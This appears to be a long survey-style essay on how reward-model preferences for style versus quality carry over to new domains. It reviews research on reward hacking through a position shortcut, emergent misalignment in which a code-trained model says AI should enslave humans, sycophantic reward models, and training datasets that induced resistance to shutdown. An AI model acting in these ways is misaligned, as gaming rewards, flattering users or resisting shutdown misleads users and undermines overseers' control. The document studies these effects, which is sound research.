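Suppose a reward model trains on chat comparisons and then judges answers to legal questions. In some test pairs, the two answers are equally good but differ in formatting, and in others they have the same formatting but differ in quality. Before training, the model picks at random, so it starts at 50% on both kinds of pair.

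| | Chat | Law | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the formatted answer | 90% | 82% | 32/40 = 80% |
| Chooses the better answer | 80% | 62% | 12/30 = 40% |

By this measure, style carried over twice as well as quality. But suppose the same model, trained directly on legal comparisons, could choose the better answer only 65% of the time, which is 15 points above chance. Chat training then achieved 12 of those 15 points, which is also 80%. The first calculation describes what a user of the model would see, while the second helps to tell whether the preference failed to transfer or the model just didn't know much law.

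The test should also record how far apart the scores are, because when two answers differ only in formatting, even a tiny bonus for style decides which one scores higher. A style preference could lose nine-tenths of its strength between chat and law and still appear to transfer completely, whereas a similar loss in the ability to judge quality would probably cause visible errors.

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, used a similar design, with an answer's position in place of its style. They trained copies of each model on school mathematics problems turned into multiple-choice questions. Option A was always correct, so a model could earn full reward either by solving the problems or by always choosing A. They trained other copies on the same questions with the options shuffled, then tested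 all the copies on shuffled mathematics questions and on 50 questions about subjects such as biology, logic and management.

After training with the answer always at A, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on 99% of the mathematics questions, compared with 33% for the copies trained on shuffled options. On the other subjects, the figures were 77% and 27%. The gap was therefore 66 points in mathematics and 50 points in the other subjects, so 76% of it carried over.

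There is no matching figure for quality, because a model that always chooses A gets the same accuracy whatever it knows. Mishra and colleagues avoided this problem in mathematics by grading the written reasoning separately. According to an AI judge, Qwen2.5-3B reached the right answer in its reasoning but then chose a wrong option on 66% of the problems, although the figure was only 19% when measured by an automatic check of the final number. Grading the reasoning on the other subjects in the same way would provide the missing figure for quality.

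The habit also depended on the model. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, but Llama 3.1 8B was right 82% of the time after training on shuffled options and only 31% of the time after training with the answer always at A. Being able to solve the problems didn't reliably stop a model from learning the shortcut.

### Learning ChatGPT's manner without its knowledge

The best-known evidence for the asymmetry comes from *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). At the time, many developers were training small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some said their models nearly matched it. The team trained its own imitation models on up to 150 million tokens of conversations that people had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's.

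The table shows how much of the gap to ChatGPT the imitators closed. For the style measures, the ChatGPT column compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, which gives a practical upper limit. The last two rows are for a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions.

| Measure | Before | After | ChatGPT | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% | 97% |
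| Adds a summary when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% | 87% |
| Correlation with ChatGPT's answer length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 94% |
| Authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Factual accuracy, trained on general conversations | 20% | 15% | 31% | −45% |
| Factual accuracy, trained on similar questions | 20% | 27% | 31% | 64% |

This contrast isn't a fair test of whether content quality transfers less well than style. ChatGPT had far more factual knowledge than LLaMA. The imitators could learn to write lists from conversations on any topic, but could learn an answer about a baseball final only from a conversation that mentioned it. They also learned from demonstrations rather than preferences.

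Style transfer may explain part of the fall in factual accuracy. The usual scoring for Natural Questions requires an exact match with a short reference answer, so a correct name inside a chatty paragraph can count as wrong. Training on 6,000 similar questions with brief answers may have helped by teaching the expected form as well as the facts. Answer format can't explain everything, because the models trained on general conversations also failed to improve on multiple-choice questions and programming.

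Gudibande and colleagues found that starting from a larger model helped much more than training on more conversations, and concluded that imitation mostly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has. Later results with stronger models are more encouraging. For example, the long reasoning demonstrations in *Ministral 3* improved the model's accuracy as well as changing its style.

### From one preference dataset to another

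*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao et al., 2026) tests how well reward models judge answers from datasets they weren't trained on. It studies weak-to-strong training, in which a large model learns from a smaller model's labels on comparisons. This setup imitates a future in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves. The paper also trains large models on the datasets' original labels, which makes it possible to separate the effect of a new dataset from the effect of poor labels.

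The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B reward models trained on the original labels of three helpfulness datasets. The last row shows how often the preferred answer was the longer one.

| Training data | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |
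| None (always choose the longer answer) | 56% | 59% | 56% |

Models trained on one dataset and tested on another kept 48% to 86% of the advantage over guessing that came from training on the test dataset itself, about two-thirds on average. The HelpSteer3 model did worst on Anthropic Helpful, where it was only about two points more accurate than a rule that always picks the longer answer. When a small model supplied the HelpSteer3 labels, the large model's accuracy on Anthropic Helpful fell to 54.4%, lower than the rule's.

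Changing the dataset lowered scores by an average of 5.2 points across all the models and datasets, including three about harmlessness, even with the original labels. Ordinary weak-to-strong training lowered them by a further 1.2 points, so most of the loss came from the change of dataset.

Neither figure separates quality from style. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets differ in prompts, answer style and how annotators judged the answers. The preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, so a model that learned to recognize good long answers might judge short ones poorly. The annotators may also have disagreed about what makes an answer good, in which case a model could judge quality consistently and still lose accuracy.

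Training on a different dataset sometimes worked better than training on the target dataset. A Llama model trained on RAIL, one of the harmlessness datasets, correctly judged 96.5% of the pairs in another, PKU-SafeRLHF, while a model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself correctly judged only 89.3%. Length may have helped here too, since the shorter answer usually won in both datasets.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, changed fewer things at once. In one test, the prompts changed from Reddit posts to news articles, but the same group of annotators judged the summaries. In another, the prompts stayed the same but a different model wrote the answers. The reward model inside a DPO policy did worse than an ordinary reward model in both tests. Across several datasets, the two were about equally accurate on familiar data, but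 on unfamiliar data the DPO policy's reward model was less accurate by about 3 points on average and by up to 7. The training method therefore causes some of what looks like a failure of quality to transfer.

### A gap that was there before training

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports similar tests on policies. In one, Llama 3.1 8B was trained to summarise Reddit posts, first on demonstrations and then with DPO, and tested on both Reddit posts and news articles. A language model judged whether each summary was better than one written by a person.

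| Stage of training | Win rate, Reddit | Win rate, news | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29 |
| After Reddit demonstrations | 59.6% | 36.1% | 24 |
| After DPO on Reddit comparisons | 89.9% | 58.1% | 32 |

The win-rate gap between Reddit posts and news was already 29 points before any training. It was 32 points at the end, which Karouzos and colleagues treat as a sign that DPO specialised too much in Reddit posts. But DPO itself raised the win rate by 30.3 points on Reddit and 22.0 on news, so 73% of its effect carried over. For demonstrations and DPO combined, the share was 94%. The share for DPO was smaller in another model, Olmo 3 7B, at 57%. After training on demonstrations from both domains, DPO on Reddit comparisons raised that model's win rate by 46.3 points on Reddit and 26.5 on news.

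These shares are rough, because human-written summaries may be easier to beat in one domain than in the other. They also combine quality with style, since the judge gave one verdict on each summary as a whole. Still, they show that much can carry over even when a large gap remains after training.

A small gap between domains can also mislead, by making quality seem to transfer when it may not have. In a second test, models trained on answers from AskEngineers, a Reddit forum, and then answered questions from AskCulinary, a cooking forum. Win rates in the two domains stayed close. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that this is because helpfulness transfers more readily than the stylistic demands of a particular kind of summary, which would be the opposite of the usual asymmetry. But training raised Llama's win rate from 54.6% to 60.7% on engineering questions and only from 61.4% to 61.5% on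 cooking questions. The base model was already good at answering cooking questions, so the small gap is almost no evidence about transfer.

The engineering style may have carried over even if the extra helpfulness didn't. When someone asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, the trained model wrote about dripping fat, smoke and the risk of an oven fire. When the researchers told the judge to penalise answers that didn't suit a cooking forum, this model's win rate fell by 3.8 points. But a model trained on demonstrations from the cooking forum itself lost 3.5 points, so the drop may simply reflect stricter judging rather than the engineering style.

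The clearest copying of style came from training on another model's summaries. When a larger model wrote the preferred news summaries, Llama's win rate on news rose to 78.5% after DPO. Llama also began to build summaries from phrases the larger model used, like "The article discusses" and "The author argues". This pattern appeared in about 10% of Llama's summaries, almost the same rate as in the larger model's, but in only about 0.2% of those written by people. The judge didn't penalize the pattern, perhaps because it saw one summary at a time and couldn't detect the repetition across them.

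### Votes on mathematics, judgements on everything else

The strongest evidence against the asymmetry comes from the data behind WorldPM. Before training their main models, Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs of answers from each of several sources, including the mathematics board of Stack Exchange, and compared the results on five benchmarks.

| Training data | Arena votes | Checkable answers | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
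|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, all boards | 62.8% | 62.1% | 76.7% | 84.4% | 72.5% |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 75.0% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 59.5% | 77.0% | 60.7% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 69.0% | 60.9% |

The model trained only on votes about mathematics did about as well as the one trained on every board. It also beat the models trained on Quora and Reddit, even though those sites cover far more subjects. The quality of the comparisons evidently mattered more than whether they covered the subjects in the test.

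Style alone probably can't explain this. A model that judged only by length and formatting would be right about half the time on RM-Bench, while the mathematics-trained model was right 75% of the time. But the benchmark includes mathematics, where this model had an obvious advantage, and safety prompts, which are comparatively easy. Unlike RM-Bench, Arena votes reward style. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how much the mathematics-trained model relied on style in other subjects, so the result shows that a good deal of judgement can carry over, but it doesn't show whether style carries over even better.

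Tests of the full WorldPM models suggest that some parts of content quality transfer more easily than others. On tests with checkable answers, more data helped the largest model but not the smallest. Models of every size improved with more data on three tests in which the worse answer contained a planted factual error, missed the point or left something out. Apparently a small model can learn to notice that an answer in an unfamiliar subject is off topic or incomplete well before it can tell whether a difficult solution is correct.

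The benefit of training on the forums also grew with model size. The next table compares the reward models trained on HelpSteer2, with and without earlier forum training. It gives their accuracy on tests of correctness, adjusted for length and formatting.

| Test | 7B, without | 7B, with | 72B, without | 72B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 71.0% | 71.6% | 69.9% | 77.2% |
| Programming | 72.2% | 73.6% | 70.5% | 78.8% |
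| Following instructions | 58.8% | 57.3% | 59.2% | 63.6% |
| Knowledge of many subjects | 63.6% | 66.5% | 70.2% | 75.0% |
| Graduate-level science | 56.3% | 56.7% | 57.7% | 59.6% |

The forum votes improved the larger model's judgement of correctness by 2 to 8 points and the smaller model's by at most 3 points. The votes were the same for both models, so the difference must come from how well each model could use them. However, Stack Exchange has many questions about mathematics and programming, so only some of these tests count as new domains.

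### Missing knowledge or failed transfer?

Content quality may transfer poorly because of what a model learned to prefer, or only because the model doesn't know the new subject. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) separates these explanations with a measure called elicitation, which is a model's accuracy in the new domain divided by the accuracy that training on that domain can achieve. The paper applies this measure to reward models on 69 pairs of datasets.

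A 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to judge answers to programming problems judged answers about US history with 84% accuracy, which was 87% of the accuracy achieved by training directly on history. That percentage overstates the transfer, because guessing would be right half the time and so would reach 52% on the same measure. Counting only accuracy above 50%, the model achieved about 73% of the gain from direct training. Programming and history have little in common, so this looks like good evidence that a preference for quality can transfer.

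But Clymer and colleagues don't think the model had learned to judge quality. They also tested it on prompts where the best answer differed from the kind of text that usually looks best. One prompt asked for the name of an animal that barks, told the model not to use capitals, and added that using them would earn it $100. The reward model often preferred answers that broke the instruction. It also preferred accurate answers when the instructions asked for inaccurate ones, and answers that repeated common human mistakes.

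A lack of ability can't explain most of these failures. On most of the 69 tests, a model trained on up to 650 examples from the new domain was nearly perfect, which suggests that it already had most of the knowledge it needed. The original reward models chose the text that was more predictable to the language model on 70% of the test examples, but chose the correct answer on only 66%. In ordinary tests, the more predictable answer is usually the better one, so the models' apparent preference for quality may have been a preference for something that accompanies it.

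Larger models in the same study generalised better to new subjects but not, on average, to the tests designed to expose such substitutes. The models were small by current standards, and a few hundred examples can teach a model something new about a task, which would make its earlier ability look greater than it was. But the result complicates any claim about how well quality transfers, because a preference can carry over from programming to history without being a preference for correct answers.

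### Bad behaviour spreads too

Some traits that have little to do with style also spread widely. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, for example saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment and found it in several other models.

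Emergent misalignment is a problem for any theory that only simple surface features spread, because counting words or asterisks would not identify a hostile answer. But by the ratio used above, the effect carried over only weakly, since a change of about 80 points in code produced a change of 20 points elsewhere. This comparison is loose because flawed code and hostile advice aren't the same behaviour. It is still unclear how the behaviour spreads, according to Nature Asia's summary of the research.

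Safer behaviour can also transfer. In a third test by Karouzos and colleagues, Olmo 3 7B was trained on safer and less safe answers about cybercrime, then tested on requests about violence. With KTO, a training method that labels each answer separately as good or bad, the share of safe answers rose from 35.9% to 74.5% for cybercrime and from 48.2% to 76.5% for violence. So 73% of the effect transferred, about the same as for the habit of choosing option A. With DPO, the effect was smaller and 51% of it transferred. Refusals often use stock phrases, which may have made transfer easier, but the model still had to recognise a new kind of harmful request.

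These results don't fit well with the simple view that style transfers and content doesn't. A tendency to be hostile or cautious can apply to almost any prompt, as can a tendency to use lists, while knowing whether a particular proof is valid applies to very little else.

### How measurement can exaggerate the difference

Quality can appear to transfer less well than style because it is harder to measure. Words can be counted without error, but people checking answers make mistakes, and they may make more of them in a new domain. Suppose training makes a model 20 points more accurate in both an old and a new domain, so the whole effect transfers. If the checkers are wrong 5% of the time in the old domain and 20% of the time in the new one, the measured gains are 18 and 12 points, and only 67% of the effect appears to transfer.

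Automatic checking removes much of this problem in mathematics and code, but it doesn't help with legal advice or essays, where checkers are likely to make the most mistakes and researchers would most like to know whether quality transfers.

Researchers also tend to look for style transfer where it does harm. Unlike a wrong answer, which is a failure in any domain, a numbered list is a failure only where the reader wanted something else. If a model learns to write numbered steps for recipes and then uses them for first aid, readers will probably find them useful and nobody will report a shortcut. YapBench, for example, deliberately includes only prompts that need a short answer. Tests like this are good for finding unwanted habits, but they can't show how often a habit is useful.

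This affects how much harm a transferred style does, but not how widely it transfers. A ratio based on increases in answer length or formatting would count helpful cases along with harmful ones. Separating them still requires a judgement about each task.

### When the claim holds

The claim that content quality transfers less well than style holds best for subjects that a model can't judge well. A preference for correctness can transfer only if the model recognises which answers are correct and its training rewarded correctness rather than something that usually accompanies it. When both conditions hold, there is little evidence for the claim.

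The difference should therefore shrink as models learn more, and results from the larger WorldPM models suggest that it does. It may last longest in cases like the animal that barks, where a model has the knowledge it needs but has learned to prefer the wrong thing.

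## Why is it hard to predict what a shortcut will do on new kinds of input?

A shortcut's effect on new kinds of input is hard to predict because the training data rarely determines which rule a model has learned. A model that favours long answers to how-to questions might be responding to the number of words, the number of steps or how much the answer covers. These rules lead to different choices when a question needs only one word. Style preferences often carry over, so we can reasonably expect some preference in a new subject, but it is much harder to predict how strong it will be, which answers it will favour and whether it will do harm.

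### Three rules that fit the same data

Suppose someone asks how to descale a kettle. The winning answer has 150 words and six steps, while the losing answer has 60 words and three steps, and leaves out rinsing. If every pair in a preference dataset resembled this one, a reward model could learn to prefer longer answers, answers with more steps, more complete answers, or a mixture, because all three preferences pick the winner.

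Now someone asks for the chemical symbol for gold.

| Answer | Words | Steps | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Au." | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| "Au. Gold is a soft yellow metal that people have used in coins and jewellery for thousands of years." | 19 | 0 | Yes |
| "1. Find gold in the periodic table. 2. Read off its symbol, Au." | 11 | 2 | Yes |

The length rule favours the sentence about coins, and the step rule favours the numbered list. The completeness rule rates all three answers equally, because each one gives the symbol.

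Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held back from the same dataset. This test can't distinguish these rules, because they agree on the held-back pairs too. Even if two rules disagreed on 2% of pairs, their accuracy could differ by at most two points, which is less than the margin of error of nearly three points for an accuracy of about 70% on 1,000 pairs.

This problem is called underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-back data. They trained networks that differed only in their random starting point. The networks did about equally well on ordinary tests but behaved differently under new conditions. For example, networks that detected diabetic eye disease varied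 much more on images from a camera type missing from the training data.

Real preference datasets contain some pairs in which length, steps and completeness don't all favor the same answer, but the datasets differ in which features they can test. Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. If both answers in every pair use bold type, for example, the labels contain no evidence about bold type. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures how relevant a trait is to a dataset's comparisons. Bold and italic text scored 0.60 for votes from a public chatbot arena but only 0.02 for PRISM. A reward model trained only on PRISM would learn very little about bold type from the labels, so its reaction to bold type would depend mostly on what it had learned before.

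A theory of training could in principle predict which of several equally good rules a network will learn. *Patterning* (2026) draws on one such theory, in which training favours the solution with the lowest "local learning coefficient", roughly a measure of its complexity. That would help to rule out complicated rules, but length and the number of steps are both simple rules. Predicting which of the two a particular network will learn would require measuring the coefficient for each rule in that network.

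### Five reward models with different biases

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, four of them close to the best available, and found that all five had biases involving length, confidence and sycophancy, though the details varied from model to model. For the sycophancy test, the researchers used only questions that the reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The reward models favoured the wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases.

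Three of the five reward models came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and were trained the same way, but from different language models. They agreed with wrong suggestions 24%, 31% and 43% of the time. A reward model from another developer, built on a Llama model of the same size as Skywork's, agreed 58% of the time. The bias therefore depended on both the training process and the starting model, and a forecast based only on the preference data would have missed part of it.

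Fein and colleagues also found that reward models favour or penalise the writing styles of particular language models. They measured how probable an answer was under one language model relative to a panel of others, then checked whether this correlated with the reward. The correlations were weak on average, at about 0.1 in either direction, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Testing a reward model on one language model's answers may therefore be a poor guide to how it will score another's.

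The effects of correcting a shortcut can be just as hard to predict. Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer. Ideally, a reward model would favour high confidence on the questions it can judge correctly. Removing the directions associated with confidence from one Skywork model's representations raised the correlation between favouring high confidence and judging correctly from 0.18 to 0.39. In another Skywork model, where confidence had apparently carried useful information, the same correction lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. Halving the correction's strength avoided this drop.

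The correction failed for sycophancy because Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. Even the length correction needed some adjustment before they used it to choose among answers to general requests. They recomputed it from general requests instead of school mathematics, and the new version improved the length-adjusted win rate for four of the five reward models.

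### When suppressing one bias strengthens another

Correcting for one feature can also lead a model to exploit a related one instead, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. In their length-penalty experiment, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, while average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and accuracy on open-ended trivia fell from 56% to 41%. One likely reason is that a model can shorten an answer by leaving out expressions of doubt, and reward models tend to give answers with such expressions lower scores anyway.

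Knowing that two features are related isn't enough to predict the substitution. Lamparth and colleagues also examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for the model and the prompt. But when they trained a model with a length penalty, their measure of sycophancy didn't change significantly, even though this correlation suggested it might rise.

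They also proved that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a substitution, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The outcome also depends on the policy that developers train with the corrected reward model. In a simplified version of their setting, each feature of a policy's answers follows a bell curve and varies independently of the others. Training then changes a feature's average by

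variance × weight in the reward / β

where β is again the strength of the penalty for straying. Suppose a corrected reward model gives quality a weight of 1 and confidence a weight of 0.5, with β at 1.

| | Quality variance | Confidence variance | Change in quality | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 1 | 0.1 | +1 | +0.05 |
| Second policy | 0.1 | 1 | +0.1 | +0.5 |

Training mostly improves the first policy's answers, but mostly makes the second policy sound more confident. The reward model and its score on any benchmark with fixed answers are the same in both cases.

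The effect of correcting for a shortcut can also be hard to predict. One published correction for length fits a curve to the relationship between length and reward, then subtracts the curve from the scores. When Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models on AlpacaEval, the average correlation between length and reward across all the answers together fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But a policy's possible answers compete only with other answers to the same prompt. Within individual prompts, the four newer reward models now favoured shorter answers, and three of those four had a stronger length preference than before. On school mathematics, by contrast, all five ended up favouring longer answers.

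Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found none that reported enough to rule out substitution. Twelve reported improved policies but didn't track the full range of other features. Those corrections may well have worked, but the published evidence doesn't show whether they also strengthened another bias.

### Do corrections work outside the data they were fitted to?

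If a model relied on one clearly defined shortcut, removing it should help in every subject where the shortcut does harm. Three recent methods partly test this.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, trained reward models on counterfactual pairs. They took 50,000 comparisons in which the longer answer had won and had GPT-4o mini rewrite the answers, either changing the length while keeping the meaning or making the content worse while keeping the length. If changing only the length usually reversed a reference model's choice, they treated the original comparison as biased. They then matched the two answers' lengths and labelled the original loser as the winner. These new labels came from the reference model's reversals, and no person checked which answer was better.

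The table shows how an existing 3-billion-parameter reward model changed after training on this data. The first four tests come from RewardBench and the last three from RewardBench 2, where the model chooses among four answers instead of two.

| Test | Guessing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 50% | 71.8% | 49.1% |
| Harder chat | 50% | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Safety | 50% | 33.4% | 52.9% |
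| Reasoning | 50% | 42.0% | 49.5% |
| Arena votes won by a much shorter answer | 50% | 24.9% | 49.3% |
| Factual accuracy | 25% | 36.4% | 46.1% |
| Mathematics | 25% | 35.0% | 24.4% |
| Following precise instructions | 25% | 27.5% | 19.7% |

Kim and colleagues describe the new results as more balanced, but on every test with two answers the scores are within three points of guessing. The training seems to have removed a preference that often led the model to choose the worse answer, without giving it much ability to judge quality. Factual accuracy is the main exception, while the mathematics score fell to the level of guessing.

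Yet the new reward model was useful for training a policy. Using it instead of the original made the policy's answers to general requests 45% shorter and raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate against a Llama 2 chat model from 19% to 37%. Someone who saw only this result might have expected the new reward model to be better at judging mathematics too.

DynaCF, which Liu and colleagues tested on two Qwen3 models, uses counterfactual answers to set the weight of each training pair. During training, it repeatedly removes features such as formatting and stock phrases from the winning answer and measures how much that answer's lead over the losing answer changes. Pairs sensitive to these edits get less weight, but never less than a tenth of the normal amount.

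Liu and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on RM-Bench. Accuracy on hard comparisons rose by 8.7 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter one. Averaged over all difficulty levels, the smaller model gained 5.7 points in chat and 8.2 in safety, but only 1.9 in mathematics and 0.8 in code. The larger model gained 4.0 points in chat and between 1 and 2 points each in safety, mathematics and code. On RewardBench 2, the smaller model gained 2.6 points and the larger one 0.1. The benefit extended beyond the training data, but it was uneven and mostly smaller for the larger model.

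The timing of the measurements also mattered. Accuracy on hard comparisons fell from 41.3% to 38.5% when Liu and colleagues calculated each pair's sensitivity once, before training, but rose to 50.0% when they kept recalculating it. A reward model has no settled preferences before training, so early measurements can't identify the pairs that will later encourage a shortcut. Those pairs are therefore probably hard to find by inspecting the data alone.

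In the third method, from *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues estimated each training pair's "susceptibility", meaning how giving it more weight would change a reward model's errors on the easy, normal and hard parts of RM-Bench. They then changed the weights of about 74,500 pairs to raise accuracy on the hard part while lowering it on the easy part, and retrained the model. For the roughly 5% of pairs given a negative weight, they swapped the winner and the loser.

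| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | −25.0 | +1.1 | +36.0 |
| Mathematics | −11.4 | −2.2 | +13.7 |
| Code | +0.2 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Safety, should refuse | −6.3 | +0.7 | +2.9 |
| Safety, should answer | −44.1 | −16.8 | +14.2 |

*Changes in accuracy, in points.*

In chat, the model relied much less on style but judged answers of matching style about as well as before. The biggest surprise was in safety, on prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless and should get a full answer instead of a refusal. Since refusals are usually short, a preference for longer answers had been helping the model choose correctly. Without that preference, its accuracy on the easy comparisons of this kind fell from 96% to 52%. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to a small group of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed this with a further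 experiment.

These results don't show whether the correction works in domains it wasn't fitted to, because the method used all the RM-Bench domains to set the weights. RewardBench 2 is a more independent test, although the researchers also consulted it when choosing their settings. Accuracy there fell by 1.4 points. A version of the method with separate targets for each domain raised overall accuracy on RM-Bench by 1.7 points but lowered it by 4.3 on RewardBench 2, apparently because it was fitted more closely to RM-Bench.

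The weights calculated for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model also reduced the bias in smaller and larger Gemma models, and to some extent in a Llama model. This suggests that the method detected a real property of the training pairs, even though its effect varied so much between subjects.

### Testing in the new setting

For now, the most dependable way to predict a shortcut's effect is to test the model on the kind of input it will be used on. For example, a developer planning to use a reward model for legal questions in Korean can collect Korean legal answers, rewrite each one in a richer or plainer style, and compare the scores. With 400 pairs, the share in which the richer version scores higher has a margin of error of about five percentage points. Recording the size of the score differences also lets the developer compare them with the differences due to quality.

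Some of the pairs should therefore contain one correct and one incorrect answer, with style varied independently of correctness, as in RM-Bench. The developer also needs to know what Korean users want from a legal answer, since a list that helps with a court procedure may be a nuisance when someone asks for a filing deadline.

The next step is to see which answers the reward model selects. Lamparth and colleagues recommend generating several answers to each prompt, or running a short round of policy training, and then measuring changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. They advise using at least two starting models because the result can depend on the policy. These tests can still miss a feature that nobody thought to measure, and they require knowing the new setting in advance.

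### Reading the preference data first

Describing the preference data automatically can suggest which features to test. Movva and colleagues first convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses these differences using a small number of features. Theirs has 32, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A language model describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", and a regression estimates how much the feature affects an answer's chance of being preferred.

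On average, these few features captured 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. Including the prompt in the embeddings didn't improve the predictions, which fits the idea that a model can learn much of what preference data contains from the answers alone. Another explanation, offered by Movva and colleagues, is that answers often repeat the prompt's important details.

The descriptions can reveal problems before training. Among the LMArena votes, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points, more than any other feature that Movva and colleagues highlight from that dataset. When they relabelled the harmful examples and trained a reward model on the result, its safety score rose by 37% without lowering its overall performance. But their analysis leaves out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code, partly because embeddings are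 unlikely to capture correctness. It therefore can't predict when style will outweigh correctness in those subjects.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use a similar description to decide what a model should be allowed to learn. To test their methods, they planted traits such as formality, overconfidence and mentioning goblins in 5% of a model's training prompts. The traits appeared after training, often at different rates on two sets of test prompts. In one method, they added an instruction asking for the trait during training and removed it afterwards, so that the model would connect the trait with the instruction instead of showing the trait everywhere. This and two other methods reduced most of the traits substantially. Deleting the words that expressed a trait was less reliable when the trait was spread throughout an answer.

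*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) works backwards from a strange behaviour to the training data. Some models rejected true statements, apparently because their training data contained many examples of correcting false ones. Removing some of those examples, or adding examples of accepting true statements, reduced the problem. This method is useful for repairing a model, but only after someone has noticed the behaviour.

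### Predicting side effects before training

A few researchers have made forecasts before training and then checked them. In one test in *From Data to Behavior* (2026), training on harmless-looking data made a model more likely to name the panda as its favourite animal. The rate rose from 13.4% before training to 30.0% after. The forecast was 25.8%, so the method predicted about three-quarters of the increase. Searching the data for keywords or related meanings did not reveal this effect.

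In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts on a much larger scale. They used automated searches to build 6,575 small datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. One consists of everyday questions with no sign of distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. The models learned by imitation and the behaviours were mostly not stylistic, so the results are only indirect evidence about style preferences.

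Twenty-one machine learning researchers read samples from these datasets and chose the likely side effect from a list of eight. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, because many datasets caused several of the listed behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time, but part of its lead came from often choosing resistance to being shut down, which two-thirds of the datasets caused. In 57% of cases, it chose the behaviour that the dataset was designed to produce. The search favoured datasets with surprising effects, so the effects of ordinary training data may be easier to predict.

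Ye and colleagues built the datasets using one small Qwen model, then trained five other models on them. For 72% of the datasets, the side effect appeared in all five. The figure was 84% when all the AI judges had predicted the effect correctly and 53% when none had, so the effects hardest to foresee were also the least consistent. Some didn't reappear even when the researchers retrained the same model on the same data, so the best possible forecast for such effects is a probability.
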